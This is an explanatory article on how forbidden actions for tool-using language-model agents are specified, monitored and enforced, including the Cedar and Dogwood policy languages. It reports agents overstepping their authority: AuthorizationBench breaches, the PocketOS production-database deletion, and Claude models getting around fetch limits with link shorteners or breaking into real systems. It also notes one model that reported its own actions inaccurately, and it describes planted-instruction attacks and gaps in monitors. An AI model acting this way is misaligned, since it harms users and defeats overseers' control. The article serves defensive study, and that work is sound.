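# Specifying the actions a software agent must not take, and verifying that it does not take them

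## What does it mean to forbid a software agent an action?

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. In current agents, a large language model chooses the steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that send email, move money, edit files or run commands. Some calls do irreversible damage, such as wiring money to the wrong account or deleting a database. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has reason to decide beforehand which actions it must not take, and to want stronger assurance that it will not take them than the model's usual good behaviour provides.

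People were specifying forbidden actions and verifying that programs avoid them before language models existed. Computer security has dealt for decades with what one program may do to another's files, and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about how programs behave, has its own terms for events that must never happen. Work on agents borrows most of its concepts from these two fields. The concepts are harder to apply to agents because a model's next step is hard to predict and text from outsiders, such as an incoming email, can steer it.

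### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. The software around it turns it into an agent by running a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the arguments each tool takes.
2. The model answers with a structured request: the name of a tool and values for its arguments.
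3. The application runs the tool with those values.
4. The application sends the output back to the model, along with everything that came before.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without requesting a tool.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one pass through the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wants a diagram in a project's README file. The model requests the tool `shell` with the command `cat README.md` and a working directory. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the next prompt. One message from the user can lead to hundreds of such calls.

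Between steps 2 and 3, the request exists only as structured text, and no tool has run. A *monitor* is a program outside the model that compares the requested action with a set of rules during this interval. It can block the action or stop the agent.

To block a tool call, a monitor has to run where the tool runs, which is not always the developer's application. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and a code sandbox, on its own servers, and the call has usually finished by the time the application receives the response. A monitor inside the application can record such a call but not block it. Codex's sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools that users connect through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools) have to enforce their own limits.

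### Actions, traces and plans

An *action* is one tool call, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments. The arguments belong to the definition because the same tool can be harmless or ruinous depending on them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of monitors for agents, works with an assistant that has two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, and three rules:

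- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never let one day's transfers to any recipient add up to more than a cap *c*.
- P3: after the user revokes the assistant's access, send nothing further.

The *action space* is the set of all actions an agent could take. Ray writes it as *A* = ⋃<sub>σ</sub> {σ} × *D*<sup>ar(σ)</sup>, which pairs each tool σ with every combination of values from a data domain *D* that fills the tool's ar(σ) arguments. Even with only two tools, the set is infinite if the body of an email can be text of any length. Rules can't list a verdict for each action, so they rely on *predicates*, yes-or-no tests such as "the recipient is approved", which sort infinitely many actions at once. The space can also change while the agent is working, because an MCP server can alter its list of tools mid-conversation, as Bolin mentions.

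The *trace* is the sequence of actions taken so far, with their results. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that plans and monitors an agent's tool calls, uses the term this way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and assistant, but not the model's internal reasoning. The wider definition is useful for P3, because the revocation comes from the user. A list of tool calls alone would not contain it, so the monitor would need another record of whether access still stands.

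A *plan* is what the agent proposes before acting. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, defines it as a finite sequence of actions. Plans in the work of He and colleagues can branch. They are graphs whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are tool calls, each with a condition that must hold before the agent may follow it. One of their plans for cancelling an airline booking looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is 24 or less and declines otherwise. The plan needs the branch because nobody can know the result of the lookup when the plan is made.

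Reasoning about a plan before it runs also requires a *tool contract* for each tool, a statement of what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. In an example from He and colleagues, a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and returns a confirmation number.

### Three kinds of prohibition

The *rule set* is all the written rules together. It defines the *prohibited action set*, which contains the actions forbidden to the agent, either always or given the present state and trace. A *breach* is an executed action or trace that breaks a rule. Prohibitions differ in how much a monitor must examine to recognise a breach.

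Some actions are wrong whatever came before. A company might forbid its assistant from ever wiping a disk or transferring more than $10,000 at once. Kekatos and colleagues call such rules action-local, because the call itself contains everything needed to judge it. They find that the rules in existing agent defences mostly stay close to this pattern: a limit on the amount, a short list of callable tools, or a requirement to ask the user before any deletion. P1 is nearly action-local too, because the text and the recipient are both arguments of the call and the monitor otherwise needs only the approved list. But it is hard to check because, as Ray notes, only a fallible judge can evaluate the predicate "contains personal data". A program can check P2 and P3 exactly.

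Other actions are forbidden only in certain circumstances. Under P3 the same email is acceptable before the revocation and a breach after it. Airline policy supplies a richer case: the agent may not cancel a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. He and colleagues turn this into a formula over the trace, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*c′* : No-Flown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true

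For every call *c* that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call *c′* that checked the same reservation and found no flight flown. The formula uses a fact about the trace (a check came back clean) as a substitute for a fact about the world (nobody has flown). The check may be out of date if a flight departs before the cancellation. Limiting the time between the two calls makes this less likely. Kekatos and colleagues treat such time limits as a separate class, which includes, for instance, rules under which consent is valid for only 24 hours.

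The monitor's source of information about the circumstances also matters. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that attaches permits, requirements and forbids to tool actions, reads the circumstances from a snapshot of the underlying database and a journal of earlier events, and does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence. A test by Kekatos and colleagues supports this caution. One planted line of text defeated a simple rule about where a piece of data had come from in 94 to 99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged.

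A rule can also forbid a sequence of actions whose steps are each allowed on their own. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the standard example, a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file, because doing so could leak the file. A monitor enforcing this rule only needs to remember whether a read has happened. P2 requires more memory. If the cap is $1,000 and the assistant transfers $600 and later $500 to the same recipient on the same day, each payment is within the cap but the total exceeds it, so the monitor must keep a running total for each recipient and day. Attackers exploit such sequences. STAC, a benchmark of 483 recorded attack chains built from steps that look harmless individually, reports success rates above 90%.

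A monitor with access to the trace can treat a ban on a sequence of actions as a ban on the last one. If an agent may send a recipient at most $1,000 a day, then after it sends $600, any transfer of more than $400 to that recipient is forbidden until the next day. This only works if the trace records the events the rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules of the form "no destructive action without an earlier approval" and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The recordings contained no approvals, so the condition could never be met, and each rule became a ban on a type of action, which a list of keywords would have enforced just as well.

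### Forbidden regions

People often care more about how things end up than about what the agent does. A *forbidden region* is a set of states of the world that the agent must never bring about. P2 is easy to express as a forbidden region, which contains every state in which some recipient has received more than *c* today.

Most states of the world are too detailed to write down, so a definition has to simplify them. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files, whether it is inside a protected directory and whether an irreversible call has executed. Three such facts give at most eight states. The forbidden region is the set of states in which the harm has occurred, and in the model no later action leads out of them. A "shield" (their name for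 the rules a monitor applies) lists the permitted actions for each state. The list always includes HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a human.

Forbidding a set of states covers actions that nobody thought to list. A file can be lost through a delete tool, a shell command or an overwrite, and all three lead to the same state. The drawback is that a monitor receives only the requested action and must predict what state it will lead to.

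Researchers also disagree about what to count. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks are annotated with forbidden states, marks a run as unsafe if the agent executes or merely proposes a forbidden side effect. A monitor that blocked every such proposal would prevent all breaches without changing the number of runs marked unsafe, so the benchmark's unsafe rates are not comparable with breach rates.

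### Denylists and allowlists

Any list of actions leaves some out, so the monitor also needs a rule for when the agent requests an unlisted action. The monitor permits unlisted actions under a *denylist* and forbids them under an *allowlist*.

Computer security experts have long preferred allowlists, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. The classic 1975 statement of the principle is to refuse every action unless there is a stated ground for permitting it. The reason is that the designers of a large system will overlook something. If they leave a legitimate action off an allowlist, the request fails, somebody complains and the list gets corrected. But a request for a harmful action missing from a denylist succeeds, and it may be a long time before anyone notices.

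Ray's three rules, taken alone, work as a denylist. If the assistant were given a third tool that deletes files, none of the rules would apply to it, so every deletion would go through. However, P1 contains a small allowlist of approved recipients, so an address that nobody considered gets no personal data.

The idea also applies to sequences of actions. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the sequences of tool calls allowed for a task, and a call goes ahead only if the calls made so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of an allowed sequence. This guards against combinations of calls that no one foresaw, but the policy's author has to anticipate every legitimate way of doing the task.

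Denylists tend to let through actions the deployer meant to forbid (a *miss*), while allowlists tend to stop actions the deployer meant to permit (a *false block*). Baheri and Wei give the limiting case of false blocking, a "safe and useless" shield that meets every safety requirement by permitting only HALT in every state.

### Prohibitions and duties

P1, P2 and P3 have a logical form in common. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a requirement *P* as the set of executions that satisfy it, and call it a *safety property* if

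∀σ : σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀β : σ<sub>*i*</sub>β ∉ *P*

Here σ is an execution, σ<sub>*i*</sub> its first *i* steps and β any continuation. The formula means that if an execution violates the requirement, it has done so by some particular step, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. The trace up to that step is a *bad prefix*. The transfers of $600 and $500 form one. If the recipient returned the money a minute later, the balance would recover, but the day's transfers would still add up to $1,100.

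By contrast, no finite trace violates a duty to do something eventually. If a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, for example, a missing confirmation may still come. Alpern and Schneider call such a requirement a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies it. Ray uses this payment duty as an example of what a monitor cannot enforce if it acts only before each call. Such a monitor cannot reverse a payment, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

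Adding a deadline can turn a requirement that is not a safety property into one that is. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is. Likewise, if the requirement is "confirm within an hour", a run that reaches the end of the hour without a confirmation is a bad prefix. A monitor can report the breach at that point, but it still cannot produce the missing confirmation by blocking actions.

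Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In an ordinary instruction such as "pay the invoice without exceeding the cap", paying the invoice is the liveness part and staying under the cap is the safety part. A monitor that blocks actions enforces only the safety part. An agent that does nothing breaks none of Ray's rules, so evaluations need two figures. *Conformance* is the share of tasks run without any breach, whether or not the agent finished them, and the idle agent scores 100% on it. The *safe success rate*, which Dantas and colleagues treat as the main measure of enforcement, is the share of tasks completed correctly and without any breach, which is zero for the idle agent.

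### Specifying, checking and enforcing

Dantas and colleagues divide keeping an agent within its limits into three tasks. *Specifying* means turning what people want into rules precise enough for a program to apply. Even Ray's short list leaves questions open. "Send nothing further" clearly covers `send_email`, but it is unclear whether P3 also forbids transfers, which send money. P2 caps what each recipient gets but not the day's total, so ten recipients can together receive ten times the cap.

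*Checking* means determining whether a plan obeys the rules, ideally before any tool has run. If the assistant proposes to pay three invoices from one supplier this afternoon, adding up the amounts shows whether the plan would break P2, while there is still time to move a payment to tomorrow. *Enforcing* happens during the run, when the monitor examines each requested action and intervenes if it would break a rule. Because the model that carries out a plan may depart from it, He and colleagues keep a monitor in place even when the plan has passed every check.

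## Do agents keep to prohibitions that stand only in their instructions?

Many limits on agents are written only in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation), a project's rules file or the user's request. No monitor enforces them, so the agent stays within them only if the model complies. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that share infrastructure, explains that this happens because organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but assign tasks by the hour. For example, an agent's account may be able to cancel any automated job in a project when its ticket concerns only one, and no technical control then limits the agent to that job.

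### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured what agents do when a prohibition stands only in their instructions. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. For each case they wrote a contract containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and a list of actions outside the assignment. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and allows it to consult a forum, but the contract lists posting there from the user's account as outside the assignment. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

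The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. In every task, nothing blocks the forbidden action, but the agent can complete the task without it. They ran four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol), each with low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the runs, and a human annotator agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorisation in a sample of 100.

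Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs and none in the other 80.8%. The safe success rate was lower, at about 74.6%, because some agents took no forbidden action but didn't finish the task.

| Comparison | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Best and worst of the 24 configurations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful, and not (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% |
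| Malicious planted instruction, and ordinary pressure (87 matched pairs) | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

Models that were good at the task were not always restrained. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but also had the configuration that overstepped most often. The harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be chance (*p* = 0.12), but the difference between ordinary pressure and planted instructions probably isn't (*p* = 0.002). Defences aimed only at attackers would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

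Runs in which the agent consulted the user had fewer breaches, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain. This is a correlation, and those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user before finishing in only 8.3% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%.

The 19.2% figure does not measure the rate for everyday work, because the tasks are based on cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and each one adds some pressure to do so again. On the other hand, the judge counted only the actions listed in *O*, so an agent could overstep in some other way and still pass. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the result may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

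The figure covers both agents that ignored a limit and agents that failed to infer one. In the paper's opening example, a user called Emily asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. Emily never wrote "do not delete anything". Most people would assume that a request for suggestions doesn't authorize deletion, but an agent can get this wrong without disregarding any explicit instruction.

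### Acting before checking

Some rules permit an action only after a check, like the airline rule that allows a cancellation once the agent has confirmed that nobody has flown. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how far agents make such checks unprompted, using SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases. In one case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, and the agent should first establish that this charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and what the amount is. The agents receive the task and the tools but no list of the required evidence, so an agent that acts too early has not broken a stated ban.

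In 131 of the cases, the correct response is a single action. Across ten pairings of model and harness, the agent acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which it attempted an action. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten pairings succeeded at least 93% of the time, so their main problem was acting too early.

The same models did much better when they only had to judge an action. Shown a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it, eight of the ten pairings answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues then gave three pairings the same single-action cases both as judgments and as tasks. Accuracy was at least 95% on the judgments, and success was at most 52% on the tasks. The tasks demand more, since the agent must also find the evidence and fill in the arguments correctly. Even so, a developer who asks a model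 about a rule and gets the right answer has learned little about whether the agent will follow that rule during a task.

In a further experiment on 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. The three pairings they tested still acted in about half of the cases (23, 20 and 23). An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety produced no statistically clear reduction for any pairing, though 43 cases may be too few to detect a moderate effect. The counts fell to 6, 10 and 6 when the requester claimed that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory, although this assurance might have been expected to encourage the agents to act. Wording affects what agents do, but a developer can't count on it having the intended effect.

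### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was stored with the cloud provider Railway. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a little over a day after the deletion, and Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway soon afterwards.

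By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It needed an API token, a string that authenticates a program to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single command-line request to Railway's `volumeDelete` function, which took nine seconds to delete the volume and the production data on it.

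The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms no longer had a record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account and that the API deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it. Anyone deleting it through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, while conceding that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Those narrower tokens restrict where a program can act. Abdelwahab does not describe them as able to allow a change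 of domain while blocking the deletion of a volume, which is what PocketOS needed.

Crane wrote before the outcome was known, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered the whole database. Railway has also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

It is harder to establish what the agent had been forbidden to do. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane says the rules in the reply are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and with PocketOS's own project rules. But the quoted rule covers only commands to git, a version-control tool, and its examples are a forced push and a hard reset. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, so a monitor that enforced the rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion.

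The rule's purpose plainly covers the deletion, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so it exceeded its authority. But the quoted rule does not explicitly ban what the agent did, contrary to the popular version of the story. The agent's "confession" is also poor evidence of why it acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question, and the text may not reflect what led to the action. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. Railway could confirm the request and the token, but it is not an independent source for the rules inside Cursor.

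### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Developers have also seen agents exceed their authority in internal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in their own fetch tool. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case, and that agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

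Most of these cases fit a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. An agent that cannot finish a task as given looks for a way around the obstacle when it should stop. The link shorteners show that this can defeat technical limits as well as written ones. Anthropic believes, according to the summary, that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers.

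The incidents in cybersecurity tests were more serious. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model acting on that false description has not simply ignored a limit. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

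In a separate evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Comparing this result with the transcript scan shows that a breach rate depends strongly on which situations are counted.

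OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, partly over this kind of behaviour. The model was meant to do more complex work with less human help. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken. Developers therefore cannot assume that the next model will respect instructions better than the last. If an agent also fails to report its actions accurately, a user who relies on its report may never learn of a breach.

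### What instructions can and cannot do

Instructions have the advantage of covering situations nobody foresaw. A denylist would have stopped the false police tip only if someone had thought to include police tip forms, whereas a model can infer from an ordinary request that it shouldn't invent a witness. Instructions can also change with every task, which permissions seldom do, and they can tell the agent to ask when it is unsure. They often work. In AuthorizationBench, agents avoided every listed action in about four out of five runs, even though a forbidden action was available and the situation encouraged it.

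An instruction is only part of the text from which a model produces its next action, and the rest can outweigh it. The instruction can also be lost when a conversation outgrows the model's working memory and the agent software condenses older text. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), this is apparently how the agent OpenClaw lost a user's order not to delete email without approval.

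A good record of compliance doesn't guarantee future compliance either. The lowest breach rate that Zhang and colleagues measured was 10.5% of tasks. At that rate, if breaches are independent across tasks, the chance of at least one breach in ten tasks is 1 − 0.895<sup>10</sup>, or about 67%. Better models may lower the rate, but no number of successful tests can rule out a breach on the next run.

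Crane concluded from the deletion that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that the services an agent calls must enforce prohibitions. Crane is right about actions that someone can name in advance. PocketOS knew that a tool for managing domains should not delete volumes, and a token without permission to delete them would have saved the database regardless of how the model interpreted the rule about git.

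## In what languages are forbidden actions written down?

A monitor can apply a rule only if a program can evaluate it. The rule that PocketOS's agent quoted, against destructive git commands, is written in ordinary prose, so a program could not apply it without a list of the commands that count as destructive. An author who writes rules in a policy language must settle such questions in advance. Each rule names the actions it covers, the conditions under which it applies and the verdict. An engine then computes the verdict for each requested action.

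The languages differ mainly in what a condition can refer to. In the simplest languages, a condition can refer only to the requested call. In more expressive ones, it can also refer to earlier calls, the origin of data, and duties the agent has yet to carry out. Of Ray's three rules, P1 (no personal data to unapproved recipients) concerns one call, while P2 (a daily cap on transfers to each recipient) and P3 (nothing after the user revokes access) depend on earlier events. The more a rule can refer to, the more records the monitor has to keep, and errors in those records lead to wrong verdicts.

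### Trigger, check and enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for rules on agents. In AgentSpec, P1 could look like this:

```
rule @personal_data_stays_in
trigger send_email
check
    contains_personal_data
    !is_approved_recipient
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the monitor consult the rule, here a request to call `send_email`. A change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task can also serve as a trigger. Under `check` the author lists predicates, with `!` for "not", and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The grammar has no "or", but two rules with the same response have the same effect. Under `enforce` the author chooses among four responses:

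- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the author has set in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the model of the violation and has it choose another action.

A rule is a triple (η, *P*, *E*) of a trigger, a set of predicates and a sequence of responses. It applies when η occurs and *p*(*u*, τ) is true for every *p* in *P*, where *u* is the user's request and τ is the trace.

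The language can be this short because the predicates are ordinary Python functions. `is_approved_recipient` might look up an address in a list, and `contains_personal_data` might call a classifier. The rule looks the same whether or not those functions are reliable. A predicate can also take the trace as input, so a programmer could enforce P2 by adding up earlier transfers in Python. But a reviewer would then have to study the code to learn what the rule forbids.

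An AgentSpec rule set is a denylist, because a call that triggers no rule goes ahead. Individual predicates can still contain allowlists. In tests with a household robot agent, one rule stopped the agent from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. That rule covered 96 of 250 hazardous tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three domains. Without the rules, the household agent completed between 0% and 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on which of ten categories they belonged to. With the rules it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight driving scenarios, rules adapted from earlier work raised compliance with traffic law to 100%. Some of these rules adjust the car's behaviour without blocking any action, such as one that resets the distances for following, yielding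 and overtaking when another vehicle comes within ten metres.

The results for code are more mixed. The researchers gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent never wrote the requested bug (333 of 364). For side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through clues such as timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers then inspected every flagged program and judged 58 (17%) harmless. These would have been false blocks if the rules had stopped the agent without an inspection.

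Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that the tests contained. The results therefore show that people can express such rules in AgentSpec and that the monitor applies them, but they provide little evidence about hazards that nobody has described. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a coding run.

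### Permit and forbid

AgentSpec's monitor runs inside the framework that runs the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, puts its monitor at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Customers have been able to use AWS's monitor in production since March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026). The monitor's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for specifying who may do what.

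A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by some principal (the user or program making the request) on some resource, and it can add conditions with `when` and `unless`. With names shortened, three rules for the assistant might be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 10000 };

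forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { ["landlord", "supplier"].contains(context.input.to) };
```

The engine combines all the rules in one way:

allow(*q*) ⇔ (some permit rule matches *q*) ∧ ¬(some forbid rule matches *q*)

A transfer of $400 to the landlord matches the second permit rule and not the forbid rule, so the engine allows it. The same transfer to a stranger matches both a permit rule and the forbid rule, so the engine denies it. If someone gives the assistant a tool that deletes files, no permit rule matches and the engine denies every deletion. A Cedar rule set is therefore an allowlist, with forbid rules that make exceptions to it.

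The order of the rules does not affect the verdict. Adding a forbid rule can only shrink the set of permitted actions, and adding a permit rule can never cancel a prohibition. In a large organisation, a security team can therefore write a few forbid rules and be sure that no permit rule another team adds later will weaken them.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, so a rule should not trust facts that the model supplies. In one of its examples, a bulk discount requires a "Platinum" customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. The model fills in the quantity as an argument, so the rule can limit it but cannot treat it as evidence. A rule that trusted an argument such as `manager_approved: true` would let the model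 approve its own actions.

The gateway also uses the rules when the agent asks which tools exist, leaving out any tool that the rules would deny in every case. A model is unlikely to request a tool it hasn't been told about, and if it guesses the name, the gateway still denies the call.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. This keeps evaluation fast and lets a program analyse a whole rule set mathematically. However, Cedar cannot express P2, because it evaluates each request in isolation. It can enforce P3 only if another system records the revocation and includes it in the facts about the user, where a forbid rule can refer to it.

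The gateway can enforce rules only on calls that pass through it. If it checked only calls to registered tools, it would not have received the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, and no rule in the gateway could have blocked it.

### What has already happened

In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and the verdict still follows the formula above. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause. The engine uses a log of past events to determine whether the clause is true, then passes the result to Cedar as another fact about the request, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*.

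The clause is based on metric first-order temporal logic. It is temporal because formulas can refer to earlier moments, first-order because they can compare values such as account numbers across events, and metric because they can set time limits. The formula for airline cancellations shown earlier has a similar structure. In Dogwood, P2 with a cap of $1,000 might read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
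when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (k: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (Action::"transfer"::request{
           eventResource: resource,
           input.to: context.input.to,
           input.amount: a } && tp(k)))) == spent
    && spent > 1000
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts *a* of all transfers the agent has requested to the same recipient in the past 24 hours. The variable *k* marks each request's place in the log, so that two transfers of the same amount count separately. For a first transfer of $600, the sum is 600 and the rule does not apply. When the agent requests a further $500, the sum is 1,100 and the engine denies the transfer.

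AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a simpler budget. It adds up all transfers in the past five minutes, whoever receives them, and forbids any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more. The total includes the current request, so if the agent requests three transfers of 1,000, the engine allows two and denies the third. The example uses `>=`, and a policy that allowed a total of exactly 3,000 would use `>` instead. The denied transfer is logged as an error and does not count towards later totals, so the agent could still send 999.

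The 24-hour window in the P2 rule is slightly stricter than P2 itself. If the assistant sends $600 on Monday evening and requests another $500 on Tuesday morning, the rule blocks the second transfer because the two are less than 24 hours apart, even though they fall on different days. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add windows tied to clock times.

Dogwood can also require that something has happened before it allows an action. In another of AWS's examples, the agent may transfer money only to an account it has looked up within the past hour. The engine compares the account number the lookup returned with the destination of the transfer, and denies the transfer if they differ or if there was no such lookup. This catches account numbers the model has made up, but it doesn't establish that the account is the right one, because any account the agent can look up will satisfy the rule.

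Authors must be careful when combining such examples. The lookup requirement is a permit rule with a condition, whereas AWS pairs the budget with a plain permit for transfers. If both are in the same rule set, the plain permit matches every transfer, so the lookup requirement has no effect. To enforce both limits, an author must attach the lookup condition to every permit for transfers or restate it as a forbid rule.

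The one-use approval relies on the operator `since`. If *T* stands for a completed transfer and *A* for a completed approval, the condition for permitting a transfer is

¬*T* since<sub>≤1h</sub> *A*

The condition is true if an approval was completed within the past hour and no transfer has been completed since. A transfer therefore uses up the approval, and the engine denies a second transfer until the agent gets a new one. The approval here is not tied to a particular payment. Another AWS example, for selling shares, requires the approval to match the stock and the number of shares, so an agent can't use approval for a small sale to make a large one.

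Rules can also refer to denials. One example forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine denies an account lookup. Anthropic's tests showed that agents often look for a way around an obstacle, so it makes some sense to narrow an agent's options after a denial.

All these rules depend on the log, and several features of the log limit what they can guarantee:

- **Sessions.** The log covers one session, and whoever calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. A caller who starts a new session begins with a total of zero. With the budget of 3,000, three sessions could each send 2,000 within the same five minutes. AWS says outright that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. They can restrain an agent that makes mistakes, provided that the agent has no control over the identifier.
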